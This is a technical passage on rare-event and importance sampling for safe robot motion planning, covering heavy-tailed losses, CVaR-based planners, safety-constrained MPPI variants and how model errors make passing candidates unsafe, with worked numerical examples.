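A misleading score can make a guided search worse than blind drawing. Suppose the half-blocked aisle has two gaps. The left one is 2 cm too narrow, while the right one is wide enough but requires a precise turn, and most attempts at it run 20 cm into a shelf. If 10 of the first 1,000 candidates head right and none of them ranks in the top 100, the next level starts entirely from left-hand candidates. Small changes to these rarely produce a right-hand one, so the search gets stuck at an overlap of 2 cm, whereas blind drawing would keep trying the right-hand gap.

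### Missed regions

Even with an accurate score, a search may concentrate on one safe region and stop sampling the others. CEM with a single normal distribution is especially prone to this because it represents all the elite samples with one centre. If those samples lie on both sides of an obstacle, the centre may land on the obstacle. Using several distributions helps, but they can all converge on the same region.

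Helal and Elvira tested this on a standard problem with four separate failure regions and a total failure probability of 6.4 × 10^−5. A cross-entropy method with four distributions found only two of the regions, while their method, subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS), found all four. SAIS takes elite samples from each distribution separately, so that one productive distribution can't dominate the next threshold. It also reassigns each sample to the distribution most likely to have produced it. With four distributions and the largest sample size tested, the relative error over 100 runs was 4.5% for SAIS and about 450% for the cross-entropy method.

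The rival method's best reported estimate was still 5.3 × 10^−5, within 20% of the true value, because the two regions it found contain most of the probability. A good estimate therefore doesn't show that a sampler has found every region. In planning, the missed regions matter if the actions in the region the planner found turn out to be slow, or safe only in the model.

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong estimate. Gao and Karniadakis used a problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. In the hardest version, the standard method with three components gave estimates that varied by only about 7% across 50 runs, but their average was 24% off because the method's light-tailed distributions missed the third region. Doubling the number of components raised the error to 31%.

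The paper's alternative, Safe-ICE, reduced the error to 8%, although its runs varied by 15%. "Safe" here refers to the sampler's protection against missing regions, not to safe actions. Safe-ICE draws its whole first batch from a heavy-tailed distribution, then shifts gradually to a light-tailed one as the search narrows. It also removes components as they become unnecessary. In the same test, it took an average of 2.2 rounds of 1,000 samples, compared with 3.7 for the standard method with three components and 5.0 with six.

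A robot planner could likewise start with occasional very large changes to its plan and reduce them over later rounds. Large changes would make it somewhat less precise at first, but they could reach a separate region that small changes never reach.

### When a few weights dominate

Importance sampling can fail even when it samples the event often. If one of 1,000 draws has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, it carries about half the total weight. A common measure of this imbalance is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. Here it is about four, so the 1,000 draws are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

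Long plans make this more likely because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step of a sequence is 1.2 times as likely under the original distribution as under the new one (f/g = 1.2), the sequence's weight after 50 steps is about 9,100. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can look high even when the sampler is missing an important region, because the formula uses only the draws that were made.

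Helal and Elvira show that rare-event estimates can be badly wrong in high dimensions. They kept the failure probability at 2.33 × 10^−4 while raising the number of random inputs from 5 to 100. With 80 inputs, an older method that combines subset simulation with importance sampling gave an estimate of 5.6 × 10^−12, about 40 million times too low. The cross-entropy method gave about twice the true value. SAIS gave 2.1 × 10^−4, with 6.5% variation between runs.

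That accuracy still took over 100,000 samples, with 3,000 from each of five distributions in each of seven to nine rounds. Plain sampling would need about a million for the same variation, or roughly eight to ten times as many. The reduction is far smaller than in the ideal splitting example, partly because this event is less rare, with a probability of 2.33 × 10^−4, so plain sampling needs fewer samples to begin with.

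The largest savings come from much rarer events. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a particular word appears in a language model's output. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the word more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. It tightens the penalty when the importance weights become too unequal. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method needed about 1,100 draws, and plain sampling about 92 million, to come within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repeated estimates.

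Training uses another 38,400 outputs for each event, and counting all the computation reduces the saving to about 950-fold. On the same outputs, two versions of CEM gave no measurable saving over plain sampling. A method by Dorman and colleagues, which changes an output step by step, guided by a score, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

These results depend on an unusually good score. The training raised the probability of the target word at every position, which is a much clearer signal than most planners have. The savings were also smaller when the event required three words in any order. They reached 196-fold in draws and 11-fold in total computation for the rarest such event. For the most common one, with a probability of 0.66%, training made the whole procedure take about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

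A robot that faces a new arrangement of boxes every minute would need a similar amount of training each time, unless it could train one proposal distribution to work across many arrangements. The method is better suited to measuring one important event offline.

### Samplers built for safe control

MPPI is a form of importance sampling because it weights the sampled sequences to approximate a distribution in which low-cost sequences are more common. Several variants use the planner's existing information about obstacles to try to make the samples safer before weighting them.

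Many of them use a barrier function, which grows without limit as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set. A control barrier function restricts how quickly the robot may approach that boundary. Gandhi, Almubarak and Theodorou (2023) note in *Safe Importance Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* that enforcing this restriction usually means solving an optimisation problem, which takes a lot of computation to repeat for thousands of samples in real time. They instead treat the barrier's value as an extra part of the robot's state.

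The SC-MPPI planner first corrects the current plan so that it avoids obstacles. It then calculates how the robot should react as the barrier value rises, and applies that reaction at every step of every sampled rollout, so samples that drift towards an obstacle bend away from it. The planner needs a model of the robot's motion and a smooth function that defines the safe set. In the tests, this function required knowing the position and size of every obstacle.

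Gandhi and colleagues simulated a multirotor drone crossing a field of 19 obstacles. They compared SC-MPPI with ordinary MPPI, whose cost function included the same barrier as a penalty.

| Test | Planner | Safe samples | Flights that reached the target | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, low noise | MPPI | 37.2% | 4.3% | 1.05% |
| 3 seconds, low noise | SC-MPPI | 38.5% | 68.8% | 0.84% |
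| 4 seconds, high noise | MPPI | 45% | 80.4% | 0.20% |
| 4 seconds, high noise | SC-MPPI | 58.4% | 95.2% | 3.50% |

In the three-second test, the share of safe samples hardly changed, but many more flights reached the target. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a better starting plan mattered more than the share of safe samples. Drawing more safe samples doesn't necessarily make the executed flight safer. In the four-second test, SC-MPPI drew more of them than MPPI but also had more collisions, perhaps because of its higher speed.

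Wang and colleagues also add a barrier state to MPPI, but they put it in the cost function and use it to widen the noise near obstacles. They argue that one noise level can't suit both narrow gaps and open space. Their method also requires the planner to know where the obstacles are.

*C-Free-Uniform* changes the proposal distribution more directly. Its sampler uses a local map to choose controls that spread the robot's possible positions evenly over the free space. In cluttered test environments, the resulting planner succeeded more often than existing methods with far fewer samples. It depends on the map showing the free space correctly, but no expert has to write a rule for each situation.

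Even when every sample is safe, MPPI's average of a left and a right swerve can hit the obstacle between them. Putting most of the weight on one side doesn't always prevent this. Suppose a pallet blocks the middle of an aisle, and the robot's centre has to pass at least 0.8 metres to one side of it. Two sampled paths pass it at 0.9 metres, one on the left and one on the right. With 90% of the weight on the left-hand path, the average is 0.72 metres to the left, which is still too close. Averaging preserves safety only if every point between two safe plans is also safe, which isn't the case when an obstacle has a route on each side.

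A planner can avoid this by executing the best single sample, or by averaging only samples that pass on the same side. It can also simulate the average and reject it if it collides. *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) combines several safety limits into one barrier function and derives a formula that corrects any requested control, so the planner doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem for every sample. After MPPI averages the requested controls, the same formula can correct the average before the robot acts on it.

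Rabiee and Hoagg tested the planner in simulation on a ground robot with limits on its position and speed. The guarantee depends on a correct model of the robot and on a barrier function that describes every limit. Whoever constructs that function has already done much of the work of identifying safe states, and the planner then has to find a good route among them.

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies a similar idea to a diffusion planner that requires no training. The planner starts with random plans and refines them over many rounds as it reduces the noise. A safety shield corrects the samples in every round, because repairing only the final plan might produce a movement the vehicle can't make. In tests on simulated tractor-trailers, the method succeeded more often than other ways of enforcing safety and planned in less than a second. It still needs a model of the vehicle,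 a description of the obstacles and a reliable way to correct unsafe samples.

All these methods make safe actions easier to draw by using information that plain sampling ignores. None of them helps much when the planner lacks information about what makes an action safe. For example, if the map leaves out a shelf, the sampler will treat that space as open and send candidates through it.

### Extreme bandits

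A planner with several proposal distributions must choose which to draw from next. This resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler usually tries to maximise the average payout, but a planner searching for a safe action needs only its best draw and can discard the rest.

Suppose an action is safe when its score exceeds 4.75. Two sources produce normally distributed scores, the first with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The second source is worse on average, but each of its draws is about 100 times as likely to be safe. A rule that favours the higher mean would send nearly all the draws to the first source.

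With heavy tails, the difference keeps growing. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a score above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is greater than 1, the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α). For example, a source with α = 3 and a minimum score of 5 has a mean of 7.5, while one with α = 2 and a minimum of 1 has a mean of 2. After 100 draws, the expected maximum is about 31 for the first source and 18 for the second. The second source has the higher expected maximum after about 3,100 draws, and by 100,000 draws the values are about 314 for the first and 560 for the second. The better choice therefore depends on the number of draws, but with enough draws it is always the source with the heavier tail.

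Carpentier and Valko proposed the ExtremeHunter algorithm for this problem in *Extreme Bandits* (2014). It first draws from every source, then estimates each tail from how often the scores exceed high thresholds. It uses these estimates, plus an allowance for uncertainty, to calculate an optimistic value for each source's expected maximum, and draws next from the source with the highest value. They measure its performance by the gap between its expected best score and the expected best score from always using the ideal source. Under their assumptions, this gap becomes negligible relative to the ideal source's expected best score as the number of draws grows.

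Those assumptions include tails that are close to Pareto, and the algorithm needs enough extreme scores to estimate those tails. An all-or-nothing safety check provides neither Pareto-like tails nor extreme scores. If every safe action scores 1 and every unsafe action scores 0, the mean score of a source is its hit probability, so the source with the highest mean is also the best one for finding a safe action. But the planner can't tell which source is best until it has seen some hits.

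With a graded score, looking for heavy tails is an advantage again, but only if the tail comes from the actions themselves. If a source produces extreme scores because of errors in the model, ExtremeHunter will also draw more from that source.

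## What do heavy-tailed outcomes do to the planner's estimate of an action?

After drawing a safe action, a planner still has to identify it as safer than the alternatives. Suppose its simulator is exactly right, including the odds of every gust, slip and careless pedestrian. Each rollout of an action is then a fair sample of what could happen, and the only error in the planner's estimate comes from running too few rollouts.

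Suppose Action A always loses 1. Action B loses nothing, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000, so its mean loss is 10. If the planner runs 100 rollouts of each, there is a 99% chance that none of B's rollouts includes the disaster. B's average loss is then zero, and the planner chooses B. In the other 1% of cases, B's average loss is at least 1,000, or at least 100 times the true mean.

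The planner needs about 30,000 rollouts of B to have a 95% chance of sampling the disaster at least once. One occurrence is enough to rank the two actions correctly, because B's average loss is then at least 3.3. Estimating B's mean loss with a typical error of 10% takes about a million rollouts.

The more actions the planner compares, the more rollouts it needs of each. If it has 100 actions like B and runs 30,000 rollouts of each, about five of the actions will have no disasters in their rollouts, and the planner will rank those five above A. Keeping the chance of any such mistake below 5% takes about 76,000 rollouts per action, or 7.6 million in total. At 150,000 rollouts a second, the speed of the ground-vehicle controller described earlier, this takes about 50 seconds.

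### The tail index

Action B's loss has a maximum, so its tail is not heavy in the strict sense. When the tail is heavy, a loss far larger than any seen so far is always possible. The tail index, which is the exponent α of the Pareto distributions described earlier, measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, give the formal condition, which is called regular variation. As t grows, P(L > tx)/P(L > t) approaches x^(−α), where L is the loss. In other words, multiplying a large loss by a given factor makes it rarer by about the same amount, however far out it already is. With α = 1.5, doubling the loss makes it about 2.8 times as rare. (Ahn and Kim use "tail index" for 1/α, but note that most of the literature uses it for α.)

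The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance is finite if α is above 2. Take a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5. Its density is 1.5x^(−2.5), and its mean is 3. The variance depends on the average of x², to which losses up to M contribute 3(√M − 1). This contribution grows without limit as M grows, so the variance is infinite.

The error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite, but with α = 1.5 the variance is infinite. The largest of n losses is then typically about n^(2/3), so it alone adds about n^(2/3)/n = n^(−1/3) to the average, and the total error shrinks at the same rate. The largest loss is about 100 with 1,000 rollouts and about 10,000 with a million, which adds about 0.1 and 0.01 to the average, respectively.

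| Tail index | How the error of the mean shrinks | Extra rollouts for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1 or below | The mean is infinite | No number is enough |

Heavy tails also usually make a risky action look better than it is. With α = 1.5 and many rollouts, the average loss is below the true mean about two times in three, because most samples contain too few of the very large losses. The remaining samples offset this by overestimating the mean, sometimes by a lot.

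Real losses have a limit, since a robot can do only so much damage. But if the planner runs far too few rollouts to encounter losses near that limit, its error shrinks as slowly as if there were no limit. For example, if losses follow this Pareto distribution up to a maximum of a million, a loss close to the maximum occurs about once in a billion rollouts.

### Conditional value at risk

The mean treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. An operator who can afford the second but not the first needs a different measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes. For losses that vary continuously, it is the average of the losses above v, where v is the loss exceeded with probability β. A more general definition also works when many outcomes are tied:

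CVaR_β(L) = min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/β }

E is the mean. For Action B and the worst 10% of outcomes, the minimum is at v = 0, so the CVaR is 10/0.1 = 100. It rises to 1,000 for the worst 1% and 100,000 for the worst 0.01%. Action A's CVaR is 1 at every level.

To estimate CVaR, a planner sorts the losses from its rollouts and averages the worst fraction β of them. With 100 rollouts and β = 10%, it averages the worst ten. This gives more weight to any disasters in the sample, but in 99% of cases the sample for Action B contains none, so the worst ten losses are all zero and the estimated CVaR is zero.

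CVaR is also harder to estimate than the mean because it uses only a fraction of the rollouts. *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives* (Deo and Murthy, 2020) notes that estimating CVaR for the worst 1% of outcomes takes at least 100 times as many samples as estimating the mean to the same relative accuracy. The CVaR estimate still has the slow convergence described above, because the losses above any threshold have the same tail index as the whole distribution.

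### What risk-aware planners achieve

Several recent planners use CVaR to choose actions. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) adds it to the rule tree search uses to pick its next branch. A branch's score is lowered if its estimated CVaR exceeds a risk budget, and the penalty per unit of excess rises for as long as the search stays over budget. A second version, W-MCTS, adds to the estimate a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a position more often.

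*Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces random rollouts with five fixed ones. Each rollout holds the random disturbance at one percentile throughout, and the five percentiles range from the 5th to the 95th. The planner draws a curve through the five costs, calculates a mean and a CVaR from it, and uses CEM to search for a plan that does well on a blend of the two.

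*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) describes a third planner, for robots that are unsure of their current state. The planner keeps a set of possible states, such as possible positions, and judges each action by the worst 10% of them instead of the average. This changes only how the planner calculates the cost of a step, so it works with existing search methods.

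The table compares these planners with ordinary versions that plan for the average outcome. Lower costs and CVaR are better, and a negative cost is a gain.

| Study | Task | Bad outcomes, ordinary planner | Bad outcomes, risk-aware planner | Performance, ordinary planner | Performance, risk-aware planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Highway driving | CVaR 0.70 | CVaR 0.24 | Reward 0.41 | Reward 0.84 |
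| Han and colleagues | Setting a throttle | CVaR −0.03 | CVaR −4.86 | Mean cost −7.17 | Mean cost −5.21 |
| Han and colleagues | Ordering stock | CVaR 270 | CVaR 163 | Mean cost 63 | Mean cost 141 |
| Pariente and Indelman | Laser tag | 4.03 steps in danger areas | 0.04 steps | Goal reached in 100% of runs | 100% |
| Pariente and Indelman | Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 collisions | 1.66 collisions | Goal reached in 64% of runs | 33% |

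Whether caution lowers the reward depends on the task. In the driving tests, W-MCTS reduced the worst outcomes and doubled the reward, perhaps because a car that avoids crashes also keeps moving. In laser tag, a step in a danger area earned 10 points nine times out of ten and lost 90 otherwise. The average was zero, so the ordinary planner had no reason to avoid the area, while the cautious one could avoid it and still reach its goal. In the pushing task, the route to the goal ran close to the obstacle, and the cautious planner often took a detour or gave up.

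In a stock-ordering problem, running out cost ten times as much as holding a surplus. The ordinary planner ran out in 67% of episodes. The risk-aware planner never ran out in 200 episodes, but its mean cost was more than twice the ordinary planner's.

Five fixed rollouts are not always better than random ones. In a larger test on the stock problem, the planner had a CVaR of 164 with five fixed rollouts and 209 with five random ones, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better. With 20 random rollouts the CVaR was 130, and with 50 it was 113. On the throttle task, five fixed rollouts did about as well as 50 random ones.

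Keeping luck at the same level throughout a rollout can also exaggerate the risk. In a test of battery control with real electricity data, five fixed rollouts gave a plan a CVaR of 303, while drawing luck independently at each step gave 8.8. Fixed rollouts can also miss risks, because the planner treats outcomes beyond the 95th percentile as no worse than the outcome at the 95th. Action B loses nothing at any of the five levels, so the planner would choose it with complete confidence.

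The guarantee for tree search assumes that the loss at every step is between 0 and 1. For the worst 10% of outcomes, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 148,000 visits to each position in the tree. To apply it to Action B, the planner would have to divide every loss by 100,000, so a tolerance of 1 in the original units would become 0.00001. The required number of visits would then rise to about 15 trillion. That many visits would be sufficient, but the search probably needs far fewer. If losses have no maximum, they can't be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

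None of these tests included losses as extreme as those of a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. Zhang and colleagues counted every crash as a cost of 1, so their planner treated a scrape and a fatal collision as equally bad. The dangers in Pariente and Indelman's tests had fixed penalties and occurred 10–20% of the time, often enough to appear in a few dozen samples. The throttle and stock tasks used lognormal noise, which is heavy-tailed but has finite variance. The results show that planners can act on risks that appear in a modest sample, which is much easier than finding risks the sample missed.

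### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

Even visible risks can be hard to remove. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested trained policies, which choose actions directly instead of simulating candidates. Each moment of unsafe behaviour added to an episode's cost, and the policies were trained with five standard methods designed to keep the average cost per episode within a budget of 25. On three simulated navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

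Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The clearest case of hidden risk was a policy trained with constrained policy optimisation. Its mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also performed the task badly, with a return of 2.9, while the best policies reached about 25.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including two that used CVaR in training. On the main navigation task, the return fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, but the cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. In simulated running and walking, several methods kept the cost of the worst episodes within the limit and still performed well. The difference seems to depend on how often an episode can be both safe and successful. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were both, even with a method designed to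 find them.

The researchers do not claim that this is the cause, because every success was in running or walking and every failure was in navigation. Each estimate also rests on only ten bad episodes per trained policy, but the pattern matches the weakness of heavier penalties in sampling-based planning.

### Why exponential tilting fails

Importance sampling can make disasters appear more often, but its standard form, exponential tilting, doesn't work with heavy tails. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability density by e^(θx), where θ is a positive constant, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Tilting a normal distribution only moves its centre, so moving the centre of the robot's steering distribution from 0 to 4.75 was an exponential tilt.

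If the density falls as a power of x, however, e^(θx) grows faster than the density shrinks. The tilted density then has an infinite total, so it can't be rescaled to total 1. Capping the loss makes the total finite, but unless θ is tiny, nearly all the draws end up close to the cap.

When tails are heavy, tilting also produces the wrong kind of disaster. Suppose 20 random pushes act on a robot during a manoeuvre. With light tails, a dangerous total usually comes from many pushes somewhat stronger than normal, so it makes sense to strengthen each one a little. With heavy tails, it usually comes from one enormous push and 19 ordinary ones. Strengthening all 20 a little rarely produces this pattern, and when a sample does contain it, that sample's weight may dominate the estimate.

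Deo and Murthy instead multiply every sampled input by a constant. Suppose the inputs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, and the planner doubles each draw. Draws above any threshold greater than 2 become eight times as common, and each has a weight of 1/8, so no single draw can dominate the estimate. This works because a power-law tail keeps its shape when stretched. The planner must know the probability density of the inputs to calculate the weights, and the theorem behind the method requires the loss to have finite variance.

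### Extrapolating from moderate losses

When the density is unknown, the same property makes it possible to estimate extreme losses from moderate ones. If the loss has tail index α, then for small β and β₀

CVaR_β ≈ (β₀/β)^(1/α) × CVaR_β₀

For example, if the worst 10% of rollouts lose 20 on average and α is 3, the worst 1% should lose an average of about 20 × 10^(1/3) = 43. The planner can estimate 1/α from the rollouts by choosing a fairly high threshold and averaging ln(loss/threshold) over the losses above it.

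Deo and Murthy tested extrapolation on a simulated problem with 50 random inputs, estimating how the CVaR of the worst 1% changes with the decision. Extrapolating from the worst 8%, they needed 250 samples to match the accuracy of 2,000 samples without extrapolation. The gain was much smaller with daily returns from twelve real stocks, where the method roughly halved the variance of the CVaR estimate.

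The theorems again assume a finite variance, so they don't cover a loss with α = 1.5. The method also assumes that the worst outcomes are larger versions of the moderately bad ones. This may be reasonable for a robot pushed off course by gusts, but it fails for Action B, whose ordinary rollouts lose nothing and so provide no information about the disaster. Likewise, a record of light scrapes against a shelf is little help in estimating how often the shelf will collapse.

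### Choosing the action with the lightest tail

A planner may only need to know which action is least risky, not how large the risk is. Ahn and Kim prove that for sufficiently extreme losses, the action with the highest tail index α, and so the lightest tail, is the safest by any of four common measures, including CVaR and the probability of exceeding a threshold. Their sampling policy therefore estimates α for each action from moderately large losses and picks the action with the highest estimate. After each batch of samples, it recalculates how to divide the remaining samples among the actions so that the chance of a wrong choice falls as fast as possible. ExtremeHunter, described earlier, looks for the heaviest tail instead.

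Directly comparing the actions' estimated chances of a disaster fails if the disaster is too rare to appear in the samples. A riskier action may then have an estimate of zero, which is as low as the safest action's or lower. If the second-safest action has α = 1.5, this happens once the threshold for a disaster grows faster than the number of samples to the power 2/3. For a million samples, that threshold is a loss of roughly 10,000.

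But the action with the lightest tail is not always the safest for losses that matter in practice. Suppose one action exceeds a loss of x with probability 1,000/x³ and another with probability 1/x². The first has the lighter tail, but it is ten times as likely to lose more than 100. It is safer only for losses above 1,000, which each action causes about once in a million runs or less. Ahn and Kim therefore intend the method for extreme losses, and suggest first discarding actions whose average loss is unacceptable.

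When actions have equal tail indices, the basic policy can't tell them apart and picks the wrong one at least half the time, even with a very large number of samples. An improved version also compares the size of their losses, using extrapolation. Both versions need enough large losses from every action to estimate its tail, so they are better suited to comparing ten designs offline than thousands of candidates in a fraction of a second.

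### Simulating only the scenarios that matter

Some planners have to satisfy a safety limit and don't need to estimate the average loss. A common approach is to generate random scenarios and accept a plan only if it stays within the limit in all of them. If a plan fails once in 10,000 runs on average, the planner needs about 30,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Heavy tails can make this easier, because most failures come from a single very large disturbance. Suppose an engineer can show that the robot stays safe as long as none of the 20 pushes exceeds a certain strength, and that each push has a 1-in-2,000 chance of exceeding it. About 1% of scenarios then contain a dangerous push. The planner can generate 30,000 sets of pushes and simulate only the 300 or so that contain one. This is much faster if generating the pushes takes far less time than simulating the robot.

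The saving depends on the engineer's proof. If several moderate pushes in a row can also tip the robot over, the planner will discard some of the scenarios that lead to failure. The proof also has to hold for every plan the planner considers, because a push that is harmless at walking pace may not be harmless at full speed.

### When the fitted tail is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the simulator draws pushes from the right distribution. In practice, an engineer has to fit that distribution to data that contain few extreme cases. Suppose a log contains 5,000 pushes, of which 50 exceed 10 newtons. If α is 3, one push in a million exceeds about 215 newtons. If α is 2, one in a million exceeds 1,000 newtons. If the engineer fits an α of 3 when the true value is 2, pushes above 1,000 newtons will be 100 times too rare in the simulator.

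Running more rollouts doesn't correct an error in the fitted distribution, just as it doesn't correct a wrong friction coefficient, but it does make the result look more trustworthy. Importance sampling calculates its weights from the fitted distribution, and scenario generation draws the pushes from it, so both inherit the error. Extrapolating from simulated losses does too, because those losses come from the same distribution.

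Fifty large pushes also leave α quite uncertain. Ahn and Kim cite a standard result that the relative error of the estimate of 1/α is about 1/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With k = 50, the typical error is 14%. Allowing for twice that error, an estimate of α = 3 is compatible with values from about 2.3 to 4.2, and the one-in-a-million push could be between about 90 and 500 newtons. Even this range holds only if the tail follows a power law beyond the largest push in the log.

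Ordinary data cleaning can also change the tail. For their battery test, Han and colleagues removed the most extreme 0.1% of load changes at each end of the data, and acknowledged that this made the tail smaller. As a result, no planner could encounter a change larger than the cut-off in simulation, however many rollouts it ran. An engineer who must keep such a cut-off, or who is unsure of α, can repeat the planning with a heavier tail that is still consistent with the data and check whether the planner chooses the same action.

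## How likely is it that the chosen action is safe only in the simulation?

A model can pass an unsafe action because of an error in the fitted tail, a shelf missing from the map, or a wrong friction coefficient, among other reasons. Suppose the warehouse robot's model passes 1% of unsafe candidates, counting all such errors, and 95% of safe ones. A batch of 1,000 candidates contains one safe candidate on average, so about 0.95 safe and 10 unsafe candidates pass. Only about 9% of the passing candidates are actually safe, even though the model classifies 99% of all candidates correctly.

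This follows from Bayes' rule. If f is the false-pass rate, meaning the share of unsafe candidates that pass, then the share of passing candidates that are safe is

0.95p / (0.95p + f(1 − p))

The table gives this share for several values of p and f.

| Hit probability (p) | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
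| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

When p is 0.001, the false-pass rate must fall to about 1 in 10,000 for 90% of the passing candidates to be safe. Recognising more of the safe candidates hardly helps, because even a model that passed all of them would raise the proportion of passing candidates that are safe only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of passing candidates that are safe. Out of 100,000 candidates, about 95 safe ones and 1,000 unsafe ones pass, the same ratio as before. More samples also make it nearly certain that at least one candidate passes. About 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no safe candidate, and the robot should stop in those cases. But the chance that all 1,000 unsafe candidates fail the check is only about 1 in 23,000, so the robot almost never stops.

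A better proposal distribution helps. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 lifts the share from 9% to 49%, as much as a tenfold cut in the false-pass rate would. This assumes the false-pass rate stays the same, but a guided search may raise it. Multilevel splitting, for example, ends with candidates that only just clear the obstacle in the model, so a small model error is enough to make one a false pass.

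The 9% figure also assumes that false passes are equally common in every aisle. Suppose instead that the model makes none in nine aisles out of ten but passes 10% of unsafe candidates in the tenth, perhaps because the floor there is wet. In the nine good aisles, the robot either finds a safe action or stops. In the tenth, it always finds candidates that pass, and if it picks one at random, that action is unsafe 99% of the time. Across all ten aisles, about 85% of the actions it carries out are safe. The average false-pass rate is 1% in both cases, so an engineer also needs to know how the rate varies between aisles.

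### Picking the highest score

Most planners choose the highest-scoring candidate that passes, rather than a random one, and this introduces another bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Even if a model's estimates are right on average for every option, its estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the model overestimates it.

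Suppose the robot scores each path by how far it clears the obstacles. The true clearances follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3.1 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, so about one path in 1,000 avoids contact. The model's estimate of each clearance has a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. On average, the path with the highest estimate in a batch of 1,000 has an estimated clearance of 1.5 cm and a true clearance of −0.8 cm. That path is safe in only about 14% of batches.

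Choosing the top-scoring candidate is still right in this example. With 100,000 candidates, it is safe about half the time, while a random choice among the passing candidates would be safe only about 4% of the time. A higher score is always better evidence of safety as long as the errors are normal, equally spread and unrelated to the true clearance.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average of the options, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. Half the variance in the robot's estimates comes from errors, so it should halve each estimate's distance from the average. An estimate of 1.5 cm becomes −0.8 cm, and the robot correctly rejects the path. But with this correction it would reject every path in more than 99% of batches of 1,000 paths, so the correction mostly turns false passes into stops. The engineer also has to know how large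 the errors are, including in places where nobody has tested the model.

### Which tail reaches further

The top-scoring candidate is safe only if the best safe candidate outscores the best unsafe one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyses this comparison for language models, where the candidates are correct and incorrect answers. It treats a batch of N answers as about pN correct and (1 − p)N incorrect, where p is the probability that an answer is correct, and approximates the best score in each group with extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random samples.

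As the number of samples N grows, the chance of picking a correct answer depends on the upper tails of the correct and wrong answers' scores. It approaches 1 if the correct answers' tail dominates and 0 if the wrong answers' tail does. If neither dominates, it settles somewhere in between, but with normally distributed scores this happens only when the two groups have identical distributions. Even when the correct answers' tail dominates, the failure rate with normally distributed scores falls only roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect scorer it falls exponentially.

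The outcome at small N depends on something else. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For normal scores, the group with the higher mean therefore has the advantage at first, and the group with the wider spread has it in the end. That is why results rise and then fall in the case described earlier, where wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread. The turn comes near

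n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore make the forecast useless.

The formula also leaves out p. It is an approximation for batches with many answers of both kinds, and the paper's tests on synthetic data used p from 0.05 to 0.5. When p is 0.001, a batch of 260 candidates contains 0.26 safe ones on average.

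The running example shows how much the spreads of the scores matter when safe actions are this rare. Suppose unsafe candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate passes if it scores above 2.33, so that 1% of unsafe candidates pass. Many different distributions of safe candidates' scores would let 95% of them pass. If safe scores have the same spread as unsafe ones and a mean of 3.97, the top-scoring candidate is safe in about 53% of batches of 1,000. This is close to the maximum of 63%, the share of batches that contain a safe candidate. With 100,000 candidates, the top-scoring one is nearly always safe.

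If the safe scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 2.66, the top-scoring candidate is safe in only about 5% of batches of 1,000 candidates and almost never in batches of 100,000. The chance that it is safe peaks at only about 9%, near the batch size of about 250 that the formula predicts.

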